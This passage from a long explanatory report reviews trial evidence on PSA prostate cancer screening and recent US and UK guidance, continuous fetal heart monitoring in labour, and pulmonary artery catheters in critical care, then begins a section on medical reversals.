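Active surveillance reduces the harm of the diagnoses that remain. In one study of American urology practices, the share of men with low-risk cancer who chose surveillance rose from about 10% in 2005–2009 to 40.4% in 2010–2013. But it often only postpones treatment. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) notes that some men switch to surgery or radiotherapy because they prefer it or are anxious, even when their cancer has not progressed.

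Combining MRI with surveillance could improve the balance considerably. If MRI halved the 12 extra diagnoses and surveillance spared 40% of the remaining men from treatment, between three and four men would be treated unnecessarily for each death prevented. In the earlier calculation, the break-even point would rise from 5% to about 17%, so many more men would gain from screening. This assumes that the new approach prevents as many deaths as the old one, which no trial has followed men long enough to show. Roobol and colleagues recommend screening based on each man's risk, but in a passage quoted by Universimed they still call the dangers of overdiagnosis and unnecessary procedures "considerable".

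### American recommendations

In 2012 the Task Force advised against PSA screening for men of any age. The PLCO trial had found no benefit. The European trial had found in 2009 that screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by about a fifth, but the Task Force judged that the small number of deaths prevented did not justify the harm.

The US Preventive Services Task Force changed its position after longer follow-up of the European trial. Mathur (2017), in *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, describes the draft recommendation, which advised doctors to discuss the benefits and harms with men aged 55 to 69 and let each man decide. In the final version, in 2018, the Task Force estimated that screening prevented about 1.3 deaths and 3 cases of metastatic cancer per 1,000 men over about 13 years. It gave screening at ages 55 to 69 a grade of C, meaning that the net benefit is small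 and varies between men, and told doctors not to screen men who do not want it. It still advised against screening men aged 70 and over, because older men have more complications and less time to benefit. Lin thinks the Task Force partly reversed itself on limited new data.

The patient group ZERO Prostate Cancer blames the 2012 advice against screening for late diagnoses, especially among Black men, and objects that the men most affected had no part in the decision. Prostate cancer diagnoses in the United States rose by 3% a year between 2014 and 2022, with the fastest rise in advanced cancer, according to the American Cancer Society's *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (2026). Screening reduced metastatic disease in the European trial, so less screening would probably increase it. The timing supports the group's argument, but a national trend cannot show how much of the rise the advice caused.

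The Task Force is reviewing its advice again. The questions in its research plan include whether using MRI or risk calculators before biopsy improves men's health, and how surveillance compares with curative treatment. The review has moved slowly. USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2023) lists a final research plan but no draft recommendation. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes a year and a half of cancelled meetings, dismissals and staff losses before the panel met again in November 2026. The panel did not take up its prostate screening recommendation at that meeting.

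For nearly 30 years the American Cancer Society, a charity, had advised men to discuss the test with a doctor before deciding. On 12 November 2026 it recommended a PSA test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk, and every year from 45 for those at high risk, including Black men (CBS News' *Regular prostate cancer screening recommended under new American Cancer Society guidelines*). American Cancer Society (2026) linked the change to ways of managing patients that reduce the harms of testing. Otis Brawley and Ian Schonman of Johns Hopkins University warned in The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026) that many people would notice the endorsement and overlook its limits. If they are right, more men will have the test without the careful follow-up that the new advice depends on.

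### British recommendations

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers, recommends a screening programme only if evidence shows that the whole sequence from test to treatment does more good than harm. It rejected PSA screening in 2020 because of false positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment. After receiving six requests to consider screening either all men or groups at higher risk, it commissioned a model from researchers in Sheffield.

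In November 2025 the committee published a draft that advised against screening all men, and against targeted screening of Black men or men with a family history of cancer. It proposed screening only men with variants of BRCA1 or BRCA2, genes that help cells repair DNA, with a PSA test every two years from age 45 to 61. UK NSC's *Screening for prostate cancer* explains that these men tend to develop faster-growing cancers at younger ages, so they have more to gain from screening and a lower risk of overdiagnosis. The model predicted that half of the cancers found by screening the general population at age 60 would be overdiagnosed.

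The final advice, in May 2026, was narrower still and covered only men who have both a BRCA2 variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Newer studies had found a higher risk of fast-growing prostate cancer in men with BRCA2 variants, but not consistently in those with BRCA1 variants. The government accepted the advice for England on 2 June and expects to start the programme in 2027.

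Prostate Cancer Research's *Screening Update* objects that this excludes most men at higher risk, including Black men. The charity also paid for a review by health economists in York, who criticised the Sheffield model for leaving out modern MRI-led diagnosis. UK NSC (2025) described the model as including further tests "such as an MRI scan and biopsy" after a raised PSA, so the disagreement may be over how the model represented MRI.

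The case for screening Black men is stronger than the case for screening everyone, but it is uncertain. Black American men are 2.3 times as likely as white men to die of prostate cancer in a given year and 1.7 times as likely to be diagnosed. If screening reduced deaths by the same percentage in both groups, and overdiagnosis rose in line with diagnoses, screening Black men would prevent more than twice as many deaths per 1,000 men and lead to about nine extra diagnoses for each death prevented, instead of 12. The trials cannot test these assumptions, because the European researchers did not report results by race and only 4% of PLCO participants were African American.

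The Sheffield model gave much less favourable results. It predicted that screening Black men every four years from age 50 to 62 would lead to 571 additional diagnoses and prevent 7 to 11 deaths over 15 years, or 52 to 82 additional diagnoses for each death prevented. But about 75% of British prostate cancer deaths occur at 75 or older, and most of the screened men would still be younger than that after 15 years. The predictions therefore omit much of the eventual benefit and are a poor basis for comparison with the European trial's results at 23 years.

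The committee could still change its mind. UK NSC (2026) announced in August that the Sheffield researchers would update the model for three years as good new evidence appeared. The researchers are already considering whether to define family history more precisely and whether to include newer blood tests.

### The TRANSFORM trial

Much of that evidence should come from TRANSFORM, a British trial that began inviting men in November 2025. It will test several ways of screening with PSA, MRI and genetic risk, comparing them with one another and with current practice. It is designed to identify the method that best finds more of the dangerous cancers and fewer of the harmless ones, and then to measure whether that method does more good than harm.

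The researchers plan to recruit hundreds of thousands of men and had promised to send at least 10% of invitations to Black men. In June 2026 the government added £18 million, bringing the total to £60 million. According to Prostate Cancer UK's *NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening for men with BRCA2 variant*, the second phase will now invite all Black men aged 45 to 74 who have not had a recent PSA test.

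The trial team expects to share its first data within about three years. They can show which cancers each method finds and how many men need a biopsy, but probably not how many deaths each method prevents. The European trial began in 1993 and did not report a fall in deaths until 2009.

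## Did continuous fetal heart monitoring in labour lead to healthier babies?

A doctor who suspects that a baby is short of oxygen during labour may have only minutes to decide whether to operate. A severe shortage, called asphyxia, can kill the baby or damage its brain, and some survivors have cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement. Doctors hoped that continuous heart monitoring would reveal the shortage early enough to deliver the baby unharmed.

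The monitor, a cardiotocograph (CTG), records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, using sensors on her abdomen or an electrode on the baby's scalp. Staff look at the baseline rate, how much it varies from beat to beat, and decelerations, when the heart temporarily slows. The alternative is to listen at intervals with a trumpet-shaped instrument or a hand-held ultrasound device. *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes?* (2010) describes the usual schedule as at least a minute of listening every 15 minutes, and every 5 minutes in the second stage of labour.

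Hospitals began using CTG in the 1960s. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse (2016) recount in *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section* that early advocates expected it to eliminate most cerebral palsy, which doctors then blamed mainly on asphyxia. Studies of surrogate outcomes, such as the acidity of a newborn's blood, encouraged this hope. Nobody ran a randomised trial first, because researchers thought it unethical to deny the control group the expected benefit. Trials comparing CTG with listening began in 1976, according to *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics*, a sharply critical history. By 1980, 45% of pregnant women in the United States had electronic monitoring (The New Republic's *Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous*). The share is now above 85%, according to De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025) in *When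 Evidence Fails to Change Practice*.

### What the trials found

Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017) combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve compared continuous CTG with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, and one compared it with CTG at intervals. The table shows the results for continuous CTG compared with listening. A risk ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with continuous CTG.

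| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby during or soon after labour | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) | 11 | Low |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) | 9 | Moderate |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) | 2 | Low |
| Acidic blood in the umbilical cord | 0.92 (0.27–3.11) | 2 | Very low |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) | 11 | Low |
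| Instrumental vaginal birth, such as with forceps | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) | 10 | Low |

Continuous monitoring halved seizures but did not clearly reduce deaths or cerebral palsy, and it led to more operations. According to an estimate in the 2006 version of the review, monitoring 628 women continuously would prevent one seizure and lead to 11 more caesareans. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures of one seizure prevented and 15 more caesareans among 667 women.

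These ratios depend heavily on how a hospital responds to the monitor. The largest trial, in Dublin, randomised almost 13,000 women, all of whom had one-to-one care. Tables in the Geneva Foundation for Medical Education and Research's *The Dublin randomized controlled trial of intrapartum heart rate monitoring* show 12 babies with seizures in the monitored group and 27 in the other. They also show 158 caesareans with monitoring and 144 without, a difference that chance could explain, but 528 forceps deliveries with monitoring and 407 without. In Dublin, there were about one extra caesarean and eight extra forceps deliveries for each seizure prevented. The figure of 11 caesareans reflects much larger increases at other hospitals.

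### Is the monitor accurate?

*Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) examined the records of 155,636 children born in four California counties. Two patterns on the heart-rate trace predicted moderate or severe cerebral palsy: repeated late decelerations, in which the heart slows well after a contraction begins, and reduced variability. After adjustment for other risks, abnormal traces were associated with 2.7 times the odds of cerebral palsy, which gives the monitor some clinical validity.

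But 99.8% of the babies with these patterns did not have cerebral palsy. The figures imply that about 11,000 babies had an abnormal trace, and 21 of them had the condition. The patterns also missed most cases, appearing in only 21 of the 78 monitored children with cerebral palsy, a sensitivity of 27%. Specificity was roughly 90%. Quick delivery may have prevented cerebral palsy in some of the babies counted as false alarms. But even if doctors had prevented ten cases for every one that occurred among babies with abnormal traces, about 98% of the alarms would still have been false.

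The positive predictive value is so low mainly because the condition is rare. *Forensic Analysis of Umbilical and Newborn Blood Gas Values for Infants* puts cerebral palsy at about 2 per 1,000 births and attributes only 10–20% of it to asphyxia at birth. That leaves two to four babies in 10,000 whom a monitor could help. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, far better than the real one, would detect about three of them and raise 500 false alarms. Its specificity would have to be about 99.97% for half of its alarms to be correct.

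Acidic cord blood, a sign of recent oxygen shortage, is much more common, so it is easier to predict from a trace. In *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2024) asked 120 doctors and midwives to read up to 100 traces each and predict which babies had a blood pH below 7.15. Half of the babies had a pH that low, so guessing would have been right half the time. The clinicians were right 58% of the time, and those with more experience did no better. Specificity was 63%. The paper gives an overall sensitivity of 58%, but its figures for the three professions range from 50% to 56%, which implies an overall sensitivity of about 53%.

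In ordinary use, a doctor would learn little from readings this poor. If 12% of babies have a pH below 7.15, an alarm raises the probability that a baby is one of them to about 16%. The clinicians had only the last 45 minutes of each trace and a few clinical details, so they may do better at the bedside. They also did better with the most dangerous cases, correctly judging 80% of the babies with a pH below 6.98. Some rules for reading the traces catch more cases. *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia* cites a sensitivity of 79% to 98% for the rules from NICE, England's clinical guideline body, but a specificity of only 59% to 67%.

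A normal trace is more informative. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* describes a normal baseline with moderate variability and accelerations as strong evidence that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment.

Readers also disagree about what a trace shows. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one study cited by *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, kappa was 0.75 for the baseline rate, 0.37 for late decelerations and 0.01 for variability. The last two are the features that predicted cerebral palsy in California. Ben M'Barek and colleagues report a kappa of 0.63, but they compared each profession's majority verdict, which hides disagreement between individuals.

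Knowing the outcome can also change how experts read a trace. An obstetrician interviewed by De Vries and colleagues described an experiment in which experts read the same traces twice, six months apart. When the researchers changed the stated outcome to a bad one, experts who had approved of the care now thought the doctors should have acted differently.

### From alarm to surgery

After a positive CT scan for lung cancer, doctors can usually wait a few months and repeat the scan. An abnormal CTG leaves no time for that. Doctors cannot easily examine the baby, and if it really is short of oxygen, every minute of delay may add to the damage. *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters* notes that abnormal traces often lead to an operative delivery because doctors take them as signs of oxygen shortage. *Protocol for a randomised controlled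 trial of fetal scalp blood lactate measurement* estimates that about 15% of monitored labours produce a trace that is not reassuring, so doctors often have to decide whether to intervene.

Operating on a weak suspicion can be reasonable when the possible harm is severe. In the California data, about one flagged baby in 530 had cerebral palsy. If a caesarean always prevented it, a doctor who considered one case worse than 530 unnecessary caesareans should operate whenever a baby was flagged. But the trials provide no evidence that the operations prevented many cases. Caesareans also raise the mother's risk of infection, blood clots and death, and of a ruptured womb in a later pregnancy.

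One possible confirming test is to take a drop of blood from the baby's scalp during labour and measure its acidity. But Cochrane found that access to scalp sampling made no apparent difference to seizures or other outcomes. Dakkak and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of 33 trials in which neither scalp sampling nor a sensor for the oxygen in the baby's blood improved outcomes.

### Were the trials too small?

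Defenders of monitoring can fairly object that the trials were too small to measure its effect on deaths. About one baby in 300 died in the trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths, a trial would need about 66,000 women in each group. That total is almost four times the number of women in all the trials that counted deaths. The confidence interval for deaths includes a 41% reduction. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* mentions a 1995 meta-analysis that found fewer deaths with monitoring, although later reviews did not.

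Cerebral palsy is even harder to study. If asphyxia caused 20% of cases and monitoring prevented all of them, a trial would need about 176,000 women in each group to detect the effect. The two trials that measured cerebral palsy included 13,252 children in total.

The reduction in seizures is the best evidence of a benefit. *Epidemiological principles for the evaluation of monitoring programs* (1993) argues that early seizures are the best available measure of preventable asphyxia in babies born at or after term. If so, preventing half of these seizures should have spared some children lasting harm.

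In *Cerebral palsy among children born during the Dublin randomised trial*, Grant, O'Brien and colleagues (1989) looked for that benefit when the children were four. Nine children in the monitored group and 21 in the other group had survived seizures, and three of these survivors in each group had cerebral palsy. Among all the children, 12 in the monitored group and 10 in the other had cerebral palsy, and 16 of these 22 had shown no signs of asphyxia at birth. The researchers concluded that monitoring gave little or no protection against cerebral palsy.

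The follow-up makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Only three of the 21 survivors in the comparison group had cerebral palsy, so preventing 12 such seizures would be expected to prevent fewer than two cases. Seizures might also have effects other than cerebral palsy, such as later learning difficulties. Cochrane proposes tracing the trial babies, who are now adults, to find out whether the seizures had long-term effects.

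The other follow-up was less favourable to monitoring. *Effects of electronic fetal-heart-rate monitoring, as compared with periodic auscultation* (1990) examined 189 children born very small and premature. Cerebral palsy affected 20% of the monitored group and 8% of those checked by periodic auscultation. After noticing an abnormal heart rate, staff took a median of 104 minutes to deliver the monitored babies and 60 minutes to deliver the others, so slower action may explain part of the difference. The trial was small, and it accounts for much of the apparent increase in cerebral palsy in the Cochrane review.

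Larger comparisons have not revealed a benefit that smaller ones missed. *A prospective comparison of selective and universal electronic* (1986) compared months when a hospital monitored 37% of women with months when it monitored 79%, across 34,995 pregnancies. Rates of seizures and of stillbirth during labour did not differ significantly, while caesareans for suspected distress were slightly more common in the months with more monitoring. Small, Sidebotham and colleagues (2020), in *Intrapartum cardiotocograph monitoring and perinatal outcomes for women at risk*, found no significant reduction in deaths across nine trials in mixed and high-risk groups, even though high-risk pregnancies should offer the most scope for benefit.

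Defenders also point out that most of the trials took place before 1994 and that care has changed since. The trial figures may therefore not match the number of seizures or caesareans today. But the changes in care do not make a benefit more likely, because fewer babies now die in labour, which leaves fewer deaths for monitoring to prevent.

### Attempts to improve the reading

If monitoring failed because staff misread the traces, a computer that read them better should help. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested this in 46,042 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. All the women had continuous CTG. For half, software also analysed the trace and showed staff a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how abnormal it was, but did not advise them what to do.

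The software made no difference to the babies' health. Death or serious problems that suggested oxygen shortage occurred in 172 babies (0.7%) with the software and 171 (0.7%) without it, a risk ratio of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Development at age two was also similar among the 6,707 children with enough data.

A panel reviewed 71 babies with a bad outcome and very acidic cord blood. It judged that poor care had probably affected the outcome in 14 of 35 cases with the software and 13 of 36 without it. In most of the preventable cases, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormal trace but then made the wrong decision, which a better reading of the trace could not have corrected.

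The software also raised false alarms. About 11% of labours had a red alert. An expert checked a sample of these alerts and judged 58% valid. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* objects that the same staff treated both groups and may have learned from the alerts to read traces better unaided, which could have hidden some benefit. Staff did take scalp blood slightly more often with the software, in 10.3% of labours compared with 9.5%, but the babies were no healthier.

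Other researchers tried a different signal, the fetal electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through an electrode on the baby's scalp. Brocklehurst and colleagues describe a British trial of 7,730 women with fetal ECG monitoring, in which decision support did not significantly reduce the number of babies with acidic cord blood.

According to *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, the computer systems in the early trials mostly followed the same guidelines as human readers. Newer machine-learning models learn from the babies' outcomes instead. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* reports that these models typically score between 0.60 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and that hospitals do not yet use them routinely.

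*Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (2026) tested whether computer assistance improves clinicians' readings. The study invited 211 clinicians from 23 countries to read 100 recordings with or without assistance. Assistance raised the share of correct predictions from 54.0% to 61.4% and sensitivity from 49.3% to 61.7%, with no significant change in specificity. When the clinician and the computer disagreed, the computer was right 67.5% of the time. The recordings came from past births, so the study could not show whether better readings would lead to healthier babies, and INFANT gives reason to doubt that they would.

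The US health research agency ARPA-H is looking for better signals than the heart rate. Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026) describes a four-year, $90.7 million programme to distinguish babies in danger from those whose traces are merely hard to interpret. Its teams still have to find out which signals they can measure reliably and whether staff can interpret the results in time to act.

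## Did pulmonary artery catheters help critically ill patients?

The pulmonary artery catheter, like the fetal heart monitor, spread through hospitals before anyone had tested it in large trials. It gives doctors measurements from inside the heart that they cannot get by examining a patient, and many assumed that better measurements would lead to better treatment. When researchers ran the trials, about as many patients died with the catheter as without it.

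### What the catheter measures

H. J. Swan and William Ganz introduced the catheter in 1970. A doctor inserts it through a large vein in the neck or groin, and the blood carries a small balloon at its tip through the right side of the heart into the pulmonary artery. This let doctors place it at the bedside without X-ray guidance.

The catheter measures the pressure in the right atrium, the chamber that receives blood returning from the body. When staff inflate the balloon, it blocks a branch of the pulmonary artery. The pressure beyond the balloon, called the wedge pressure, is an indirect measure of how full the left side of the heart is.

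The catheter also measures cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute. Staff inject a known amount of cold fluid into the right atrium, and a sensor near the tip records how much the passing blood cools. Lee, Cohn and Ranasinghe (2011), in *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques*, give an equation that simplifies to:

cardiac output = k × V × (T₁ − T₂) / A

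V is the volume of fluid, T₁ the temperature of the blood, T₂ the temperature of the fluid, and k a constant that corrects for heat lost on the way. A is the area under the curve of cooling over time. A fast flow dilutes the cold fluid and carries it past the sensor quickly, so a small area means a high output.

Doctors used these readings to choose fluids and drugs. If a patient in shock had a low cardiac output and a low wedge pressure, the heart probably had too little blood to pump, and the doctor would give fluid. A low output with a high wedge pressure suggested a failing heart, so the doctor might remove fluid with diuretics, relax the blood vessels with vasodilators, or strengthen the heartbeat with inotropes. The catheter could help patients only if treatment guided by these readings worked better than treatment guided by examination and simpler tests.

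### The 1996 study

Doctors tend to use the catheter in their sickest patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would make it look dangerous. Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996) tried to remove this bias in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*. They studied 5,735 critically ill adults at five US teaching hospitals and calculated a propensity score for each, the probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive a catheter in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They matched patients who received a catheter with similar patients who did not.

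The odds of dying within 30 days were 24% higher with the catheter (confidence interval 3% to 49%). If a third of patients without a catheter died, about 38% of those with one would have died. Patients with catheters also spent longer in intensive care, and their hospital stays cost an average of $49,300, compared with $35,700 for patients without catheters.

Matching can only account for differences that researchers have recorded. Connors and colleagues calculated that a missing factor would have to make both death and use of the catheter six times as likely for a beneficial catheter to look harmful. But a much weaker factor, making both less than twice as likely, could make a catheter with no effect look harmful. A doctor's impression that a patient was getting worse might be such a factor.

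Only a randomised trial could settle whether the catheter helped patients, and earlier attempts had failed. In the 1980s, the physician Eugene Robin called for doctors to stop using it until trials showed a benefit, according to *Obituary*, Marik's (2013) critical history of the catheter. But many doctors thought it unethical to withhold the catheter. In *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* (1991), researchers randomised only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients, and excluded 52 because their doctors felt obliged to use a catheter. Eight of the 17 patients assigned to go without a catheter received one anyway, according to *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care*, a Cochrane review by Rajaram, Desai and colleagues (2013).

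The 1996 study weakened the argument that patients were safer with the catheter than without it. Experts from US health agencies and several medical specialties recommended trials, and use of the catheter in the United States began to fall.

### The randomised trials

Researchers published five large trials between 2003 and 2006. Sandham and colleagues studied patients having major surgery, and a French group studied patients with shock or severe lung failure. *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reported the PAC-Man trial, which took place in 65 British intensive care units. *Evaluation Study of Congestive Heart Failure and Pulmonary Artery Catheterization Effectiveness* (ESCAPE Investigators, 2005) enrolled patients hospitalized with severe heart failure. The last trial, in acute lung injury, compared the catheter with a central venous catheter,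 a shorter tube that stops before the heart.

| Patients | Number | Deaths counted | With catheter | Without catheter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk surgery (2003) | 1,994 | In hospital | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Shock or severe lung failure (2003) | 676 | Within 28 days | 59.4% | 61.0% |
| General intensive care, PAC-Man (2005) | 1,041 | In hospital | 68% | 66% |
| Severe heart failure, ESCAPE (2005) | 433 | Within six months | 20.0% | 17.4% |
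| Acute lung injury (2006) | 1,000 | Within 60 days | 27.4% | 26.3% |

The ESCAPE paper's abstract gives death rates of 10% and 9%, but these are percentages of all 433 patients rather than of each group.

Rajaram and colleagues combined 13 trials with 5,686 patients, leaving out ESCAPE, and found a risk ratio for death of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.08). About 30% of the patients died, so the interval excludes a benefit of more than about 15 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. It also excludes an increase in risk of about 15%, roughly what the odds in the 1996 study imply. A smaller benefit or harm remains possible. PAC-Man contributes more than half the weight in this average, so the result is most informative about general intensive care.

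The catheter injured some patients. Lee and colleagues report complications in 46 of 486 insertions in PAC-Man, most often bruising, a punctured artery or an irregular heartbeat. Nine patients in ESCAPE's catheter group had complications such as infection, bleeding or a knotted catheter, but none died from them. Some of these injuries are risks of putting any tube into a large vein, which many critically ill patients need anyway.

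Rajaram and colleagues argue that deaths are the wrong measure for a monitoring device, and suggest looking at recovery from shock and organ function instead. Counting only deaths could miss other benefits, but patients in PAC-Man spent about as long in hospital, and needed organ support for about as many days, with the catheter as without it. In ESCAPE, patients with the catheter spent an average of 133 of the first six months' days alive and out of hospital, compared with 135 for patients without it.

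One result from ESCAPE did favour the catheter. Researchers asked patients how many of their next 24 months they would give up to feel better. By the end of the study, this number had fallen by 6.2 months in the catheter group and 0.9 months in the other group. However, the patients knew which group they were in, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for missing answers. The two groups also had similar scores on a heart failure questionnaire by six months.

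### Why the readings did not help

One explanation is that the readings were wrong. Marik cites studies in which the cold-fluid method had an error of 56% to 83% against a reference method, though researchers usually accept no more than 30%. The fluid can warm up before it reaches the blood, and a leaking heart valve or the patient's breathing can distort the result. Marik concludes from animal experiments that the catheter detects only changes in output of at least 25%, but doctors judging whether fluid has helped look for a rise of only 10% to 15% in the blood pumped per beat. Lee and colleagues cite an older study that put the smallest meaningful change at 12% to 15%, so the size of the error is uncertain.

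Doctors also misread the catheter's measurements. In 1990, 496 North American doctors averaged 67% on a 31-question test about the catheter, with scores ranging from 19% to 100%. In a later survey of more than 1,000 critical care doctors, a third could not identify the wedge pressure on a clear tracing. Even specialists given the same readings chose very different treatments.

Misread catheter measurements are unlikely to explain the ESCAPE result, because the trial took place at experienced heart failure centres whose staff had extra training in using the catheter. The ESCAPE Investigators suggest that these doctors' experience let them judge the pressures well enough by examining the patient, which would leave the catheter little to add.

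The trials better support a different explanation, that doctors had no treatment target known to help. In ESCAPE, doctors aimed for a wedge pressure of 15 mm Hg in the catheter group, and the average fell from 25 to 17 in about two days. They gave vasodilators to 37% of the catheter group and 19% of the other group. The readings therefore led doctors to change treatment, which lowered the pressure, but patients did not live longer or spend less time in hospital. Errors in measuring cardiac output can't easily explain this, because the targets were pressures.

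The surgical trial also set targets, and its catheter group received more inotropes, vasodilators and transfusions but did not have fewer deaths. In the lung injury trial, a protocol told doctors how to respond to the readings. These results count against the common defence that the catheter failed because doctors had no plan for using it. Marik adds that wedge pressure does not predict whether a patient will respond to fluid, and that attempts to raise cardiac output have not helped medical patients and harmed them in one trial.

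Aiming for certain blood flow targets may help surgical patients, but any benefit may not depend on the catheter. Rajaram and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 trials in which early treatment to improve blood flow more than halved the odds of death. However, those trials combined the catheter with other interventions, and Marik notes that newer trials have used less invasive monitors. When Rajaram and colleagues combined five trials that used the catheter to guide treatment before surgery, the risk ratio for death was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.29).

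The trials may also have enrolled the wrong patients. PAC-Man is the best evidence against this, because it enrolled only patients whose doctors wanted to use a catheter, and two-thirds of them died. ESCAPE is more open to the objection, because it enrolled patients who were stable enough to manage without a catheter. Patients at the same hospitals who received one outside the trial were sicker, and 35% of them were receiving inotropes, compared with 15% of the patients in the trial.

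### Cardiogenic shock

In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working. Researchers usually excluded these patients from catheter trials, according to *Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring in Acute Heart Failure and Cardiogenic Shock*. The review describes a study of US hospital records from 2004 to 2014 in which 35.1% of cardiogenic shock patients with a catheter died in hospital, compared with 39.2% of those without one.

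The same study gives a reason to distrust that difference. Among its heart failure patients without shock, 9.9% of those with a catheter died, compared with 3.3% of those without one. But in ESCAPE, which randomised patients with heart failure, 4.7% of the catheter group and 5.0% of the other group died in hospital or within 30 days. If differences between patients tripled the death rate among those without shock, they could easily have produced the earlier gap of four percentage points.

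The bias could favour the catheter in shock because patients who die within hours are less likely to receive one. Several registries of patients with shock link the catheter to lower mortality, but *Beyond Blood Pressure* cautions that the catheter may simply be a marker of more thorough care. *The 50‐year‐old pulmonary artery catheter* (Leurent, Delmas and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study of 364,001 US admissions for shock after a heart attack, in which mortality was similar with and without the catheter after researchers matched the patients.

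The randomised *Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial (PACCS)*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is now testing the catheter in patients with cardiogenic shock caused by worsening heart failure. One group receives a catheter within six hours of randomisation, and the other receives none in the first 48 hours except in an emergency. The main outcome is death in hospital.

PACCS began in August 2022, and the researchers planned to finish collecting data on the main outcome in September 2025 (BiotechHunter's *Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial*). The trial was still recruiting in August 2026, according to TrialX's *Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial*, and the researchers had not published results by early December.

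The trial may not settle the question. It will enrol 400 patients, or up to 800 if an interim analysis shows it needs more. If the catheter reduced deaths from 39.2% to 35.1%, as the hospital records suggest, a trial of 800 patients would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 4,400 patients to have an 80% chance. PACCS can reliably detect only a reduction of nine percentage points or more.

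### Cardiac surgery

Many hospitals still use the catheter routinely in heart operations, and the observational evidence conflicts. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean study of 61,405 heart surgery patients in which the odds of dying within a year were 19% lower with the catheter. The benefit appeared only in hospitals that did few of these operations. *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* (Perry, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of seven other non-randomised studies that linked the catheter to more deaths.

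Perry and colleagues ran a pilot trial, PUMA, to find out whether a large randomised trial was feasible. They randomised 149 patients at three Australian hospitals to a pulmonary artery catheter or a central venous catheter. Each patient's predicted risk of dying from surgery was 2% or less. Doctors accepted the trial readily. 147 patients received the catheter they were assigned, and nobody in the central venous group needed to switch.

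Kidney injury was more common with the pulmonary artery catheter, affecting 26 of 76 patients (34%) compared with 14 of 73 (19%). The difference was barely statistically significant. A different outcome in a single patient would have made it nonsignificant, and the researchers had compared several outcomes. Perry and colleagues treat the result as a reason to measure kidney injury in a larger trial.

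No patient died within 90 days, so deaths would be hard to use as the main outcome in such low-risk patients. If 1% died without a pulmonary artery catheter, a trial would need more than 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths with one. Perry and colleagues suggest that a larger trial could instead test whether the central venous catheter is no worse. They think that result would justify giving up the pulmonary artery catheter in these operations, because the central venous catheter is cheaper and potentially safer.

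## Why do tests stay in use after trials find no benefit?

Neither the pulmonary artery catheter nor continuous fetal monitoring clearly reduced deaths in trials. American doctors have since largely stopped using the catheter but still use continuous fetal monitoring.

A medical reversal occurs when better studies find that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing without it. De-adoption means abandoning a practice after such evidence. In ordinary replacement, doctors drop a practice because something better comes along. The lung cancer trials gave doctors both reasons to drop chest X-ray screening, because X-rays did worse than CT and no better than usual care. After a reversal, doctors often have to do less, without the new option that a replacement gives them.

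### How common are reversals?

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

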